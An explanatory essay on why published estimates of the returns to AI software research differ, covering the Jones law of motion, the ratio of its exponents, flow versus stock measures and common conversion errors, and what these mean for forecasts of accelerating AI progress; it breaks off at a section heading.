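# Why published estimates of the returns to AI software research are not comparable

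## What a return to research is supposed to measure

Economists who study innovation use the term *return to research* for a number that links the effort people put into improving a technology to how much the technology improves. If the return is 0.5, one per cent more research input makes the technology, in the long run, half a per cent better than it would otherwise have been. The idea came from growth theory, where the technology was the productivity of a whole economy. Researchers have since applied it to computer chips, crops, drugs and, more recently, software. AI forecasters took it up because they want to know whether, once AI systems do AI research themselves, each improvement would take more or less time than the one before.

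Published estimates of the return to research vary widely. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives about 0.3 for the US economy, 0.83 for a chess engine, about 1.4 for computer vision and more than 3 for SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. At face value, the return to research on SAT solvers is over ten times the return in the economy at large. Some of that gap may be real, since fields differ, and some may be noise, since the vision and SAT figures each rest on a single observed growth rate. But the four estimates also use three different measures of research effort (deflated spending, tests of proposed changes, and numbers of paper authors) and different measures of output. Knowing what the return would mean if everyone used the same measures helps show how much these choices matter.

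### Elasticities and the Jones law of motion

A return to research is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. It is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For a power function Y = X^a, the elasticity equals a everywhere, so doubling X multiplies Y by 2^a, or about 1.41 when a = 0.5.

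An elasticity compares percentage changes, so it is the same whether an analyst counts researchers singly or in thousands. But it does depend on the scale used to measure technology. If one analyst records a technology's level as A and another records it as A squared, every one per cent rise in the first series is about a two per cent rise in the second, and the second analyst's return to research is twice as high.

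Most of the published estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, the Jones law of motion:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is research output, meaning the level of the technology, and I is research input, meaning whatever the analyst counts as effort. The left side is the growth rate of A, the fraction by which the technology improves per unit of time. The constant θ (theta) sets the general pace, and its value depends on the units used.

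The exponent λ is the percentage by which the growth rate of A rises when research input rises by one per cent. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or cannot split a problem into parts. At λ = 0.5, doubling research input raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy improvements run out. If A rises by one per cent and research input stays the same, A's growth rate falls by β per cent. At β = 1, a technology that has become twice as good improves half as fast, in percentage terms, for the same research input.

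Older theories of growth are special cases. If λ and β are both zero, the technology improves at a constant rate regardless of research. If β is zero and λ is 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and doubling their number doubles that rate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later found that steady progress in many fields has taken more and more research, which suggests that β is above zero.

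The law is a hypothesis, and the data do not always support it. When Erdil and colleagues fitted it to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, they could not reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13), which would mean that research input, as measured, had no effect on productivity. They could reject it for the chess engine (p = 0.004), but they could not correct for developers working harder when progress looked promising. A published return therefore depends on the law being right and on the analyst having found the A and I for which it holds.

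### The ratio of the growth rates

A permanent rise in research input immediately makes the technology improve faster, through λ. As A rises, β brings the growth rate back down. How far A ends up above its old path depends on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, which Bloom and colleagues named the returns to research effort.

The ratio has a convenient property on a *balanced growth path*, a situation in which input and output both grow at constant rates. If the growth rate of A is constant, the left side of the law is constant, so the product A^(−β) I^λ on the right must be constant as well. Its logarithm, λ ln I − β ln A, then does not change over time. Writing g_I and g_A for the growth rates of input and output, this means

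λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I.

An analyst on a balanced growth path can thus find r from two growth rates, without knowing λ, β or θ.

The formula for r uses continuous growth rates. If a field's research input doubles every year and its output triples, these rates are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 3 = 1.10, so r = ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.58. Dividing the annual percentage increases instead, 200 by 100, would give 2. This error is negligible for an economy that grows by one or two per cent a year, but substantial for AI, where inputs and outputs grow much faster.

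We can check the result against the law. Let λ be 1, so that β is 1/1.58 = 0.63. Each year, the doubling of input would by itself double the growth rate of A, and the tripling of A would by itself divide it by 3^0.63, which is 2. The two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant, as it should. They also cancel with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.315, or with any other pair in the same ratio, so we can estimate r from steady growth but not λ or β separately.

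Real data can come close to this case. In the US series, input and output are so closely correlated (0.974) that Erdil and colleagues estimate 67 years of observations are worth about three for distinguishing λ from β. Bloom and colleagues dealt with the problem by setting λ to 1 and estimating β on that assumption.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio in different notation and calls it the "return to R&D". Its rough value for AI is 1. The paper takes algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, to triple each year, as output does in the example above. It assumes that research effort also triples, because by its figures the staff of AI companies and the computing power for experiments each roughly triple every year. The ratio is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

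Away from a balanced growth path, dividing growth rates can go badly wrong. The law implies that the growth rate of A itself changes at a proportional rate of

λ g_I − β g_A.

When progress is slowing down, this expression is negative and g_A / g_I is larger than r. When progress is speeding up, g_A / g_I is smaller than r. For example, if λ and β both equal 1, the true r is 1. If research input is growing by 10 per cent a year and A, after a burst of discoveries, is growing by 30 per cent, g_A / g_I is 3. The growth rate of A is then falling by 20 per cent a year, and it will keep falling, more and more slowly, towards 10 per cent. The ratio equals r only when A grows at the same rate as research input.

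This error can be large in practice. For the chess engine, dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, nearly three times the value Erdil and colleagues obtained by fitting the law to the whole series. They show that the shortcut works reasonably well outside a balanced path if research input only ever rises and λ is large, but an analyst seldom knows beforehand whether λ is large. AI companies may also have left any balanced path they were on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

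### Why forecasters compare the number with 1

In ordinary fields, research input comes from outside, through a government or a company hiring people. AI is different because the output of the research might one day do the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary that the research organisation published alongside the survey by Erdil and colleagues, uses the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's names for two things that could follow. In a "foom", a given improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional further improvement, and progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the further improvement is less than proportional, and progress slows.

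The value of r decides between them under two strong assumptions. AI systems do all of the research, and the stock of computers that they run on stays fixed. If A measures how much research work a given amount of computing can do, then research input is proportional to A, or I = kA with k a constant. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (kA)^λ = θ k^λ A^(λ−β).

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate of A changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises, and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Since r is λ/β and β is positive, the growth rate rises exactly when r exceeds 1.

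*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages across three subfields of AI from an earlier study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling would instead take 41 per cent longer than the last. The technology would keep improving without limit, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

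The direction of change depends only on r, while its speed depends on the difference between the exponents. Halving both of the exponents that Chan and colleagues use leaves r at 1.39 but reduces the difference to 0.195, so the tenfold speed-up takes roughly 32 months instead of 17. Two studies can therefore report the same r and still imply quite different timetables.

The step from "r exceeds 1" to "progress accelerates" requires several conditions to hold, including that A measures the size of the automated workforce. This holds almost by definition if A is *runtime efficiency*, the inverse of the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability, because halving the computing needed to run an AI researcher lets the same computers run twice as many. It holds much less clearly if A is *training efficiency*, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level, which is the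 measure that existing estimates of r for AI research use. An improvement in training efficiency can yield a more capable system instead of more copies of it. Chan and colleagues extend the derivation to this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". They write that A would ideally combine gains in efficiency with gains in capability, but nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.

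The threshold for r changes if the research workforce is not proportional to A. If the workforce grows only with the square root of A, doubling efficiency adds only 41 per cent more researchers. Research input is then k√A, the exponent in the formula becomes λ/2 − β, and growth accelerates only if r exceeds 2. Cunningham and colleagues state the general condition as a product of elasticities around the feedback loop. Progress accelerates by itself if r, multiplied by the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by one per cent, is above 1. The second factor is exactly 1 under full automation with a workforce proportional to A, and only then does r alone determine whether progress accelerates.

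The derivation also treats labour as the only input to research. AI researchers use large amounts of computing for experiments, and better software may not greatly reduce the computing those experiments need. If it does not, the simple model overstates the case for a runaway, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The estimates also come from years when computing grew very fast, so some of the progress that analysts credit to software research may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues expect that to bias r upwards.

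Holding the stock of computers fixed works in the other direction. If better AI earned money that bought more computers, research input would grow faster than A alone, and a smaller r would be enough. In an example from Erdil and colleagues that covers a whole economy, output pays for capital, capital does the research, and growth becomes explosive when r plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1. If that exponent is 0.4, r needs to exceed only 0.6. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the figure of 0.3 for the US economy with a threshold of 1, which applies to a fully automated software loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

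Finally, λ and β have to stay constant, which they cannot do for ever. In the calculation where the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take less than 19 months. That is impossible, so the law must stop holding before then. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits, and that economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues let the elasticities vary from the start, which allows for a temporary spurt that ends when work that AI cannot speed up becomes the bottleneck. On either view, an r above 1 describes present conditions but does not show how long they would last.

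### Four choices behind a published number

All of this assumes that a published "return" is r, for inputs and outputs that fit the argument, but often it is something else. In the earlier example, where a field's research input doubles each year and its output triples, r is 1.58. An author may instead report λ, which could be 1 or 0.5 on the same growth figures. An author may also express the same 1.58 as 0.63, the β that results from setting λ to 1, or as a threefold increase in output for every doubling of input.

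An author must also choose which input to count and which output to measure. If the doubling refers to the number of researchers, while total research spending, including computing, quadruples, then r with spending as the input is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. If the tripling refers to training efficiency, and the computing needed to run a model of given ability falls by a third each year, then runtime efficiency grows 1.5-fold, and r with researchers as the input is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 0.58. The published number for this one field can therefore be anything from 0.5 to 3, even if all authors agree on the facts.

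## The flow of new ideas and the stock of ideas

When a company permanently doubles its research effort, the exponent λ in the Jones law determines how much faster its software will improve next month. The ratio r = λ/β determines how much better the software will eventually be than it would have been without the extra effort. Authors call both quantities returns, but they can differ widely for the same technology. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to US productivity, their best estimates were 1.33 for λ and 0.25 for r.

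### After a doubling of research input

Suppose that the level of a technology and the research input into it both double every year, and that λ and β are both 0.5. The technology is then on a balanced growth path with r = 1. Now suppose that, from some date onwards, research input is always twice what it would otherwise have been.

On that date the growth rate of A jumps by a factor of 2^λ, here 1.41. The level of A is unchanged at first, then rises above its old path while the extra growth fades.

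To find where the level ends up, we can solve the law. Moving A^(−β) to the left side gives

A^(β−1) (dA/dt) = θ I^λ.

The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides from a starting date 0 to a later date t gives

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ ∫ I^λ dt.

Research therefore adds to A^β at a rate that depends only on research input. Doubling the input multiplies every later addition by 2^λ but leaves the earlier accumulation unchanged. In the long run, the later additions become much larger than the old stock, so A^β ends up 2^λ times as high as it would have been without the doubling. A itself ends up 2^(λ/β) = 2^r times as high, which is twice as high in this example.

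| Years after the doubling | Growth rate divided by its old-path value | Level divided by its old-path value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.96 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Permanently doubling research input raises the growth rate only temporarily, except when β = 0. A permanent rise otherwise requires input to keep growing faster than before. When β = 0, progress never gets harder, so the growth rate stays 2^λ times as high forever, the gap between levels with and without the doubling widens without limit, and r is infinite even though λ is finite.

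The adjustment takes only a few years in the example because the technology improves quickly. The remaining gap, measured in A^β, halves every ln 2/(β g_A) years, where g_A is the growth rate on the old path. In the example, that is every two years. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1 after setting λ to 1, and productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year, so the gap would halve every 16 years. The full effect implied by the US return of about 0.3 therefore takes decades to arrive.

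The immediate response can also differ when r is the same. If λ and β were both 1 in the example, the growth rate would double at once instead of rising by 41 per cent, and after one year the level would be 50 per cent above its old path instead of 26 per cent. The long-run gain would still be a factor of 2.

Analysts can infer only the ratio of the exponents, r, from steady growth, so they usually know r much better than λ. Separating the constants of the law takes at least four dated observations of A. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues combined their single growth rate with a prior, a range of values that they considered plausible beforehand. Their 90 per cent interval for r runs from 0.82 to 2.42, while that for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, a twentyfold range. The median estimates of λ and r are 1.41 and 1.44. They are close because β is near 1, so a reader who saw only one of them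 could not tell from its size which return it was.

### Improvement per year and growth per year

The flow of progress can itself mean two things. The Jones law describes the growth rate, (1/A)(dA/dt). Cunningham and colleagues work instead with dA/dt, the absolute improvement per unit of time, and draw it in their diagrams as a separate variable that accumulates into the stock A. Multiplying the law by A gives their version:

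dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ.

The elasticity with respect to research input is λ in both versions, but the elasticity with respect to the existing level of technology changes from −β to 1 − β. So if improvements have a reported elasticity of 0.5 with respect to existing technology, β is 0.5. An elasticity of 0.9 would mean β is 0.1, a much milder slowdown.

Forecasters also compare a second number with 1, the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. Cunningham and colleagues use it to define a self-sustaining acceleration, and it counts both the direct effect of A and its effect through AI systems that do research. If research input is proportional to A, the total elasticity is 1 − β + λ. This exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when r exceeds 1, so the two tests agree on whether progress accelerates.

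The total elasticity and r usually differ in value. With the exponents that Erdil and colleagues fitted for the chess engine, 0.392 and 0.476, the total elasticity is 0.92 and r is 0.82. For SAT solvers, their median exponents give a total elasticity of 2.5, while their median r is 3.5. For US productivity, the total elasticity would be −3.1, compared with an r of 0.25. The total elasticity's distance from 1 is β times r's distance from 1, so the two are equal only when β is 1 or when both are 1.

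### GATE's 0.14

The lowest number in circulation measures how the flow of new ideas responds to research input. It comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. *GATE* uses the Jones law for software efficiency, with annual spending on software research as the input, and sets λ to 0.14. It labels this parameter "returns to scale in software R&D", which is easy to mistake for r.

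GATE gets the 0.14 by multiplying two numbers. The first is a λ of about 0.4, taken from the chess estimate by Erdil and colleagues. The second is 0.35, an elasticity that converts a change in spending into a change in research labour. A 1 per cent increase in spending therefore raises research labour by 0.35 per cent and speeds up progress by 0.14 per cent. A weakness of this calculation is that GATE treats the 0.4 as a response to human labour, whereas Erdil and colleagues measured input to the chess engine by the number of tests that developers ran.

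GATE's explanatory text gives 0.14 as the default for λ and 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, as the low case. Its table of software parameters lists 0.0625 as the default and 0.14 as the bottom of the range, so the two entries appear to be swapped. GATE's value of 0.0307 for the constant θ also follows only if λ is 0.14.

The 0.14 is not comparable with the 0.83 for chess or the 1.2 that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use for AI software, because those are values of r. Calculating r from the 0.14 requires dividing it by GATE's β, which is 0.32. That β comes from dividing the same 0.4 by 1.25, a typical r from the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. With spending as the input, r is then 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. This equals 1.25 × 0.35, because converting money to labour lowers the long-run response by the same factor as the immediate one.

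GATE starts with software efficiency growing by 70 per cent a year. Doubling the research budget would immediately raise that rate to 77 per cent and eventually put software efficiency about 35 per cent above its old path, which is what a return of 0.44 means. Even after the conversion from flow to level, GATE's return is about half the chess figure. The remaining difference comes from counting dollars and from using an average r instead of the one for chess.

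The 0.14 is a poor guide to the long run, as GATE's treatment of computer hardware shows. The model uses the same λ of 0.14 for hardware research, but combines it with a β of 0.077, which it derives from Davidson's earlier estimate that hardware research has an r of 5.2. With spending as the input, r for hardware is therefore 1.8, four times the value for software. Doubling either research budget speeds up progress in that field by 10 per cent at first, but the long-run gain in efficiency is 3.5-fold for hardware and only 1.35-fold for software.

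These long-run figures leave out GATE's assumed maximum for efficiency. The model multiplies the growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches that maximum. For software, the maximum in the table is 10,000 times the starting level, so the factor is a half after a hundredfold improvement. Since every path ends at the same maximum, extra spending in the full model makes improvements happen sooner but does not change the final level.

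### Output written as a power of input

In informal discussions of AI takeoff, people often shorten the law to O ∝ I^r, where O is research output and I is the effective amount of research labour. They then conclude that AI progress will feed on itself if r is above 1. Whether this conclusion is right depends on what O stands for.

If O is the level of the technology, the formula matches the long-run result above. A is proportional to I^r on a balanced growth path, and the threshold for r is 1 if the workforce is fully automated and proportional to A. But if O is the number of algorithmic improvements made in a year, it is a flow, so the exponent is λ. Progress then accelerates when λ exceeds β, whatever the value of β.

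Mistaking λ for r can reverse the conclusion. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, so full automation would lead to acceleration. But twice as many researchers produce only 52 per cent more improvement in the first year, and a reader who took the exponent of 0.6 for r would conclude that progress would slow down. The opposite mistake is possible with the fit to US productivity. Its r is 0.25, but its λ of 1.33 would pass the test for acceleration if someone used it as r.

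The usual verbal argument for the threshold is that doubling the AI workforce yields enough research to more than double the effective workforce of the next generation. That argument is about the level of the technology, so calling O "algorithmic improvements" while making it combines a description of the flow with a threshold for the level. An experiment that gave a team twice as many AI researchers for three months and counted its improvements would mostly measure λ, and comparing the result with 1 would also require a value for β.

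### Returns to cumulative research

Some authors relate the level of a technology to all the research ever done on it, measured, for example, in person-years. Both quantities are totals, but relating them avoids the distinction between flow and stock only when λ is 1, as the solution of the law shows.

If the starting level of the technology is small enough to ignore, the solution reduces to

A^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt.

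When research input has a constant value I for a time T, the integral is I^λ T, and therefore

A = (βθ I^λ T)^(1/β).

Let λ and β both be 0.5 again, so that A is proportional to I T². Doubling the number of people for the same length of time then doubles A, while having the same number of people work twice as long roughly quadruples it. Both changes double the number of person-years, so the return "per doubling of cumulative input" is one doubling of A in the first case and about two in the second. Adding time raises A more because people who work at once get in each other's way, and the law includes no such loss between people who work one after another.

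In general, doubling the number of people gives r doublings of A, and doubling the time gives r/λ doublings. The ambiguity disappears at λ = 1, because A then depends only on total person-years. It also disappears when research input has long been growing at a constant rate. Cumulative input then grows at the same rate as research input, so each doubling of cumulative input goes with r doublings of A, whatever the value of λ.

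*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the cumulative version. It defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research work. For the value of r, it draws on Erdil and colleagues' estimates of λ/β. The two definitions agree if research effort grew steadily over the years the data cover. Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, estimates the return differently. According to Erdil and colleagues, it divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input.

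Forethought explains its definition with a model in which identical AI researchers write papers and every paper is an equal step forward. In one example, the first doubling of efficiency needs 2 papers, the next needs 6 and the one after that 18. Each doubling lets the same computers run twice as many researchers, but the next doubling needs three times as many papers, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other example, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after 8 months.

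A factor of 3 per doubling corresponds to r = 1/log₂ 3, or 0.63, and a factor of 1.5 corresponds to r = 1.71. When r is calculated from cumulative papers, the result depends on where the count begins. In the accelerating example, the researchers have written 2 papers by the end of the first doubling and 5 by the end of the next. Cumulative papers have grown 2.5-fold while efficiency has doubled once, which suggests an r of 0.76, below the threshold for acceleration. The count gives the true value of 1.71 only if it includes earlier research equivalent to 4 papers, so that the total goes from 4 to 6 to 9. Real fields have the same problem because much of the work behind today's AI predates any database of AI researchers, although the error shrinks as later work makes up more of the total.

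The model also assumes that twice as many researchers write papers twice as fast, which means λ = 1. Forethought's projected timetables depend on this assumption. Each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7, Forethought finds that each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but with λ = 0.5 the increase would be only 16 per cent. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last if λ is 1, and 79 per cent as long if λ is 0.5. Forethought acknowledges that its projections leave out losses from researchers duplicating each other's work. Including them would make progress speed up more gradually when r is above 1 and slow down more gradually when r is below 1, but would leave the threshold at r = 1.

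### Counting duplicated effort twice

Analysts sometimes adjust for duplicated work before they apply the law. They might count N researchers as N^0.7 effective researchers, so that doubling the team increases effective research by 62 per cent instead of 100 per cent. This is legitimate, but it changes which λ and r belong in the rest of the calculation.

Suppose that, with plain headcount as the input, λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.4. Doubling the headcount makes progress 62 per cent faster at first and eventually raises the level of technology to 2^1.4, or about 2.64, times its old path. If the analyst instead uses N^0.7 as the input, the input already accounts for duplication, so λ is 1 and r is 1/0.5 = 2. Doubling the headcount then multiplies effective research by 2^0.7 and eventually raises technology by the same factor as before, (2^0.7)^2 = 2^1.4.

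It is a mistake to shrink the headcount and then apply the λ of 0.7, or the r of 1.4, estimated from unadjusted data. Progress would then seem to speed up by a factor of only 2^0.49, or 40 per cent, and the technology would seem to rise by a factor of 2^0.98, or 1.97. This lowers the effective return from 1.4 to 0.98, so an analyst would predict that progress gradually slows after full automation, when the same data imply that it accelerates.

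An analyst makes the opposite error by adjusting the historical input but not the future one. If the number of researchers, N, doubles every year, N^0.7 grows only 62 per cent a year. Dividing the log growth of output by that of N^0.7 instead of N raises the measured return, r, by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. An r of 1.2 on adjusted input is therefore equivalent to 0.84 on headcount. If automated researchers duplicate each other's work to the same extent as people, the threshold for the adjusted figure is 1.43 instead of 1.

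GATE multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, which does not in itself count anything twice, because the 0.35 describes how much labour extra money buys and the 0.4 describes how extra labour affects the speed of progress. The multiplication would count losses from researchers getting in each other's way twice if the 0.35 already included them.

### The error in dividing growth rates

Many published values of r are simply growth ratios, g_A/g_I, which equal r only on a balanced growth path. Dividing the proportional rate at which g_A itself changes, λ g_I − β g_A, by β g_I gives the size of the error elsewhere:

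g_A/g_I = r − [(1/g_A)(dg_A/dt)]/(β g_I).

The ratio overstates r when progress is slowing down, and the error is larger when research input grows slowly. If input is constant, g_I is zero while A keeps rising, so the ratio is infinite whatever r is. For a given slowdown and a given r, the error is smaller when λ and β are large, because the growth rate of A then returns to its steady state quickly after a disturbance.

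The chess engine's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its research input by 23 per cent. Erdil and colleagues compare the ratio of these rates, 2.4, with their fitted r of 0.83. If their exponents are right and these averages represent a typical moment, the growth rate of efficiency was falling by about 17 per cent a year. If input kept growing at 23 per cent, efficiency growth would gradually fall towards 19 per cent a year.

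Part of the gap may also come from a jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The average growth rate includes that jump in full, while the statistical model that Erdil and colleagues fitted allows for occasional large jumps.

They made the same comparison in five other fields, including linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error).

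| Field | Growth ratio | Fitted r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Chess engine | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 |

The close agreement in vision and reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the ratio works there. For the last four fields in the table, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate each. They chose their prior so that steady exponential growth of input and output was the typical case, and they used the growth ratio itself to set its time scale, which partly guaranteed that the ratio and the fitted value would agree. Only the US economy and the chess engine had enough observations for a proper test, and the ratio failed for chess, so chess may not be an outlier.

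For AI, the ratio of output growth to input growth may now err in the other direction and understate r, because research input has begun to grow faster. Suppose again that λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and that input and output have both been tripling every year. Input then starts to grow ninefold a year. Output growth can't jump to match it, so the ratio immediately falls to 0.5, then recovers to 0.75 after one year and 0.9 after two. An analyst who measured the ratio in the first few months would conclude that research had become half as productive, although neither λ nor β had changed.

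Cunningham and colleagues face this problem with their own rough value of 1, because the recent surge in computing for AI coding at OpenAI implies that research effort is growing faster than they assume. They keep the lower growth rate for effort partly because the estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, so both rates describe roughly the same period. Dividing the older efficiency growth by this year's effort growth would make the ratio misleadingly low. They consider the steady past growth of algorithmic efficiency a reasonable basis for the calculation, but do not expect it to remain one if AI research starts to accelerate, and they list measurement off the balanced path as future work.

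An analyst who assumes a value for λ can get a better estimate than the growth ratio gives. Erdil and colleagues show that the analyst can then calculate β from three dated levels of A and a record of research input between them. The method compares the growth in A with the growth in cumulative I^λ, not in I. In the earlier example with constant input and λ = 0.5, doubling the time doubles cumulative I^λ and quadruples A. That gives β = ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5 and the correct r of 1, whereas the growth ratio would be infinite. But the result depends on the assumed λ, which nobody has measured well for most software fields.

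## The same return written as doublings, exponents or rates of decline

One author may report a return to research of 0.32 for the US economy and another may report 3.1, yet the two can agree, because the first figure is r and the second is β, which equals 1/r when λ is 1. Other authors write the same return as a number of doublings, an exponent or a yearly fall in research productivity. All these forms convert exactly into r, but some conversions need another number that the author may not have reported.

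### Doublings, powers and doubling times

On a balanced growth path, the level of a technology rises in proportion to research input raised to the power r. Each doubling of input therefore multiplies the level by 2^r, which is r doublings. For example, saying that the level scales as input to the power 1.5 is the same as saying that it doubles 1.5 times each time input doubles.

The ratio of doubling times gives the same number again. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g doubles every ln 2/g years, so the doubling time of input divided by that of output is

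(ln 2/g_I) / (ln 2/g_A) = g_A/g_I = r.

If research input doubles every 12 months and output doubles every 8 months, r is 12/8, or 1.5. Over two years, input grows 4-fold and output grows 8-fold, and 4^1.5 is 8. Here we divide the input's doubling time by the output's, but when we use growth rates, we divide the output's by the input's. Reversing the order gives 0.67, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

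Doubling times also show that a high return does not require fast progress. In Erdil and colleagues' data, efficiency doubles every 9 months in computer vision and every two years in SAT solvers, yet the growth ratio is 1.45 for vision and 4.17 for SAT solvers. Multiplying each ratio by the output doubling time gives the doubling time of research input, which is about 13 months for vision and more than eight years for SAT solvers. Vision improved faster because its research effort grew much faster. Linear programming has almost the same ratio as vision, 1.51, although its efficiency takes 6.3 years to double.

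The result for SAT solvers depends on the estimate that efficiency doubled every two years. Erdil and colleagues inferred this from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. If efficiency instead doubled every 18 months, the ratio would be 5.6.

A common mistake with the doubling form is to read 2^r as 2 × r. This can happen when text copied from a web page loses its superscripts.

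| r | Correct effect of doubling input (2^r) | Misreading (2 × r) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |

The two columns agree only at r = 1 and r = 2, so the mistake will not show up in an example that uses either value. At r = 0.25, the misreading implies that doubling research makes the technology half as good.

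### Percentages in place of logarithms

In the earlier example of a field where research input doubles and output triples each year, logarithms gave a return of 1.58, and percentage increases gave the wrong figure of 2. The percentage figure also changes with the period measured, while logarithms give 1.58 for any period. Over one month of the same growth, input rises by 5.95 per cent and output by 9.59 per cent, a ratio of 1.61. Over two years, input rises by 300 per cent and output by 800 per cent, a ratio of 2.67.

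Authors do not always say whether a growth rate is year-on-year or continuous. A transistor count that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent year-on-year, but its continuous growth rate is 35 per cent. For the chess engine, Erdil and colleagues divide 55 per cent by 23 per cent and get 2.4. If those are year-on-year rates, the ratio of the corresponding continuous rates is 2.1.

Dividing percentage increases exaggerates how far a return is from the threshold of 1, sometimes badly, but it cannot move the return across that threshold. If input tripled and output doubled, for example, the result would be 0.5 instead of the correct 0.63.

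### A return of 1 still allows steep diminishing returns

Epoch AI describes a return above 1 as one where a proportional increase in research produces a more than proportional increase in output. An r of 1 means only that λ and β are equal. Both can be large, so r = 1 does not rule out diminishing returns.

If research input stays constant, A^β rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, the fourth takes 2.8 years when β is 0.5, 8 years when β is 1 and 512 years when β is 3. If λ equals β, r is 1 in all three cases.

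A return above 1 can also occur alongside steep diminishing returns. The median r for computer vision is 1.44, but the median β is 0.985, so a constant number of vision researchers would need almost twice as long for each doubling as for the one before.

Some authors use "diminishing returns" for a different effect, the loss from adding more researchers at the same time. That loss depends on λ, and r can equal 1 for any positive λ.

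### β when λ is set to 1

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set λ to 1 and report β, so a larger figure means a lower return. Their β for the US economy is about 3.1, which converts to an r of 1/3.1, or 0.32.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues explained their choice of λ in an earlier version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper. They measure research effort as spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so less talented researchers, who earn less, already count for less. They also expected losses from adding researchers to be smaller when the increase is gradual, and they found no agreement among economists on a better value. The wage adjustment corrects for differences in talent but not for duplication, because two equally able people who make the same discovery both earn full wages.

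The conversion r = 1/β holds only when λ = 1. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the law to the US data, they let λ vary and obtained a β of 5.42. The reciprocal of that is 0.18, but their λ was 1.33, so r is 1.33/5.42, or about 0.25. Comparing 5.42 directly with 3.1 also exaggerates the disagreement, because their unrounded return of 0.245 corresponds to a β of 4.1 under Bloom and colleagues' convention of λ = 1.

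The remaining difference, 0.25 against 0.32, is slightly larger than the standard error of r in the refit, which is 0.056 after Erdil and colleagues excluded simulated samples in which more research slowed progress. Changing the wage series moves the estimate about as far in the other direction. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports β values of 2.5 and 2.6 for two alternative series, which convert to returns of 0.40 and 0.38.

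### φ in growth theory

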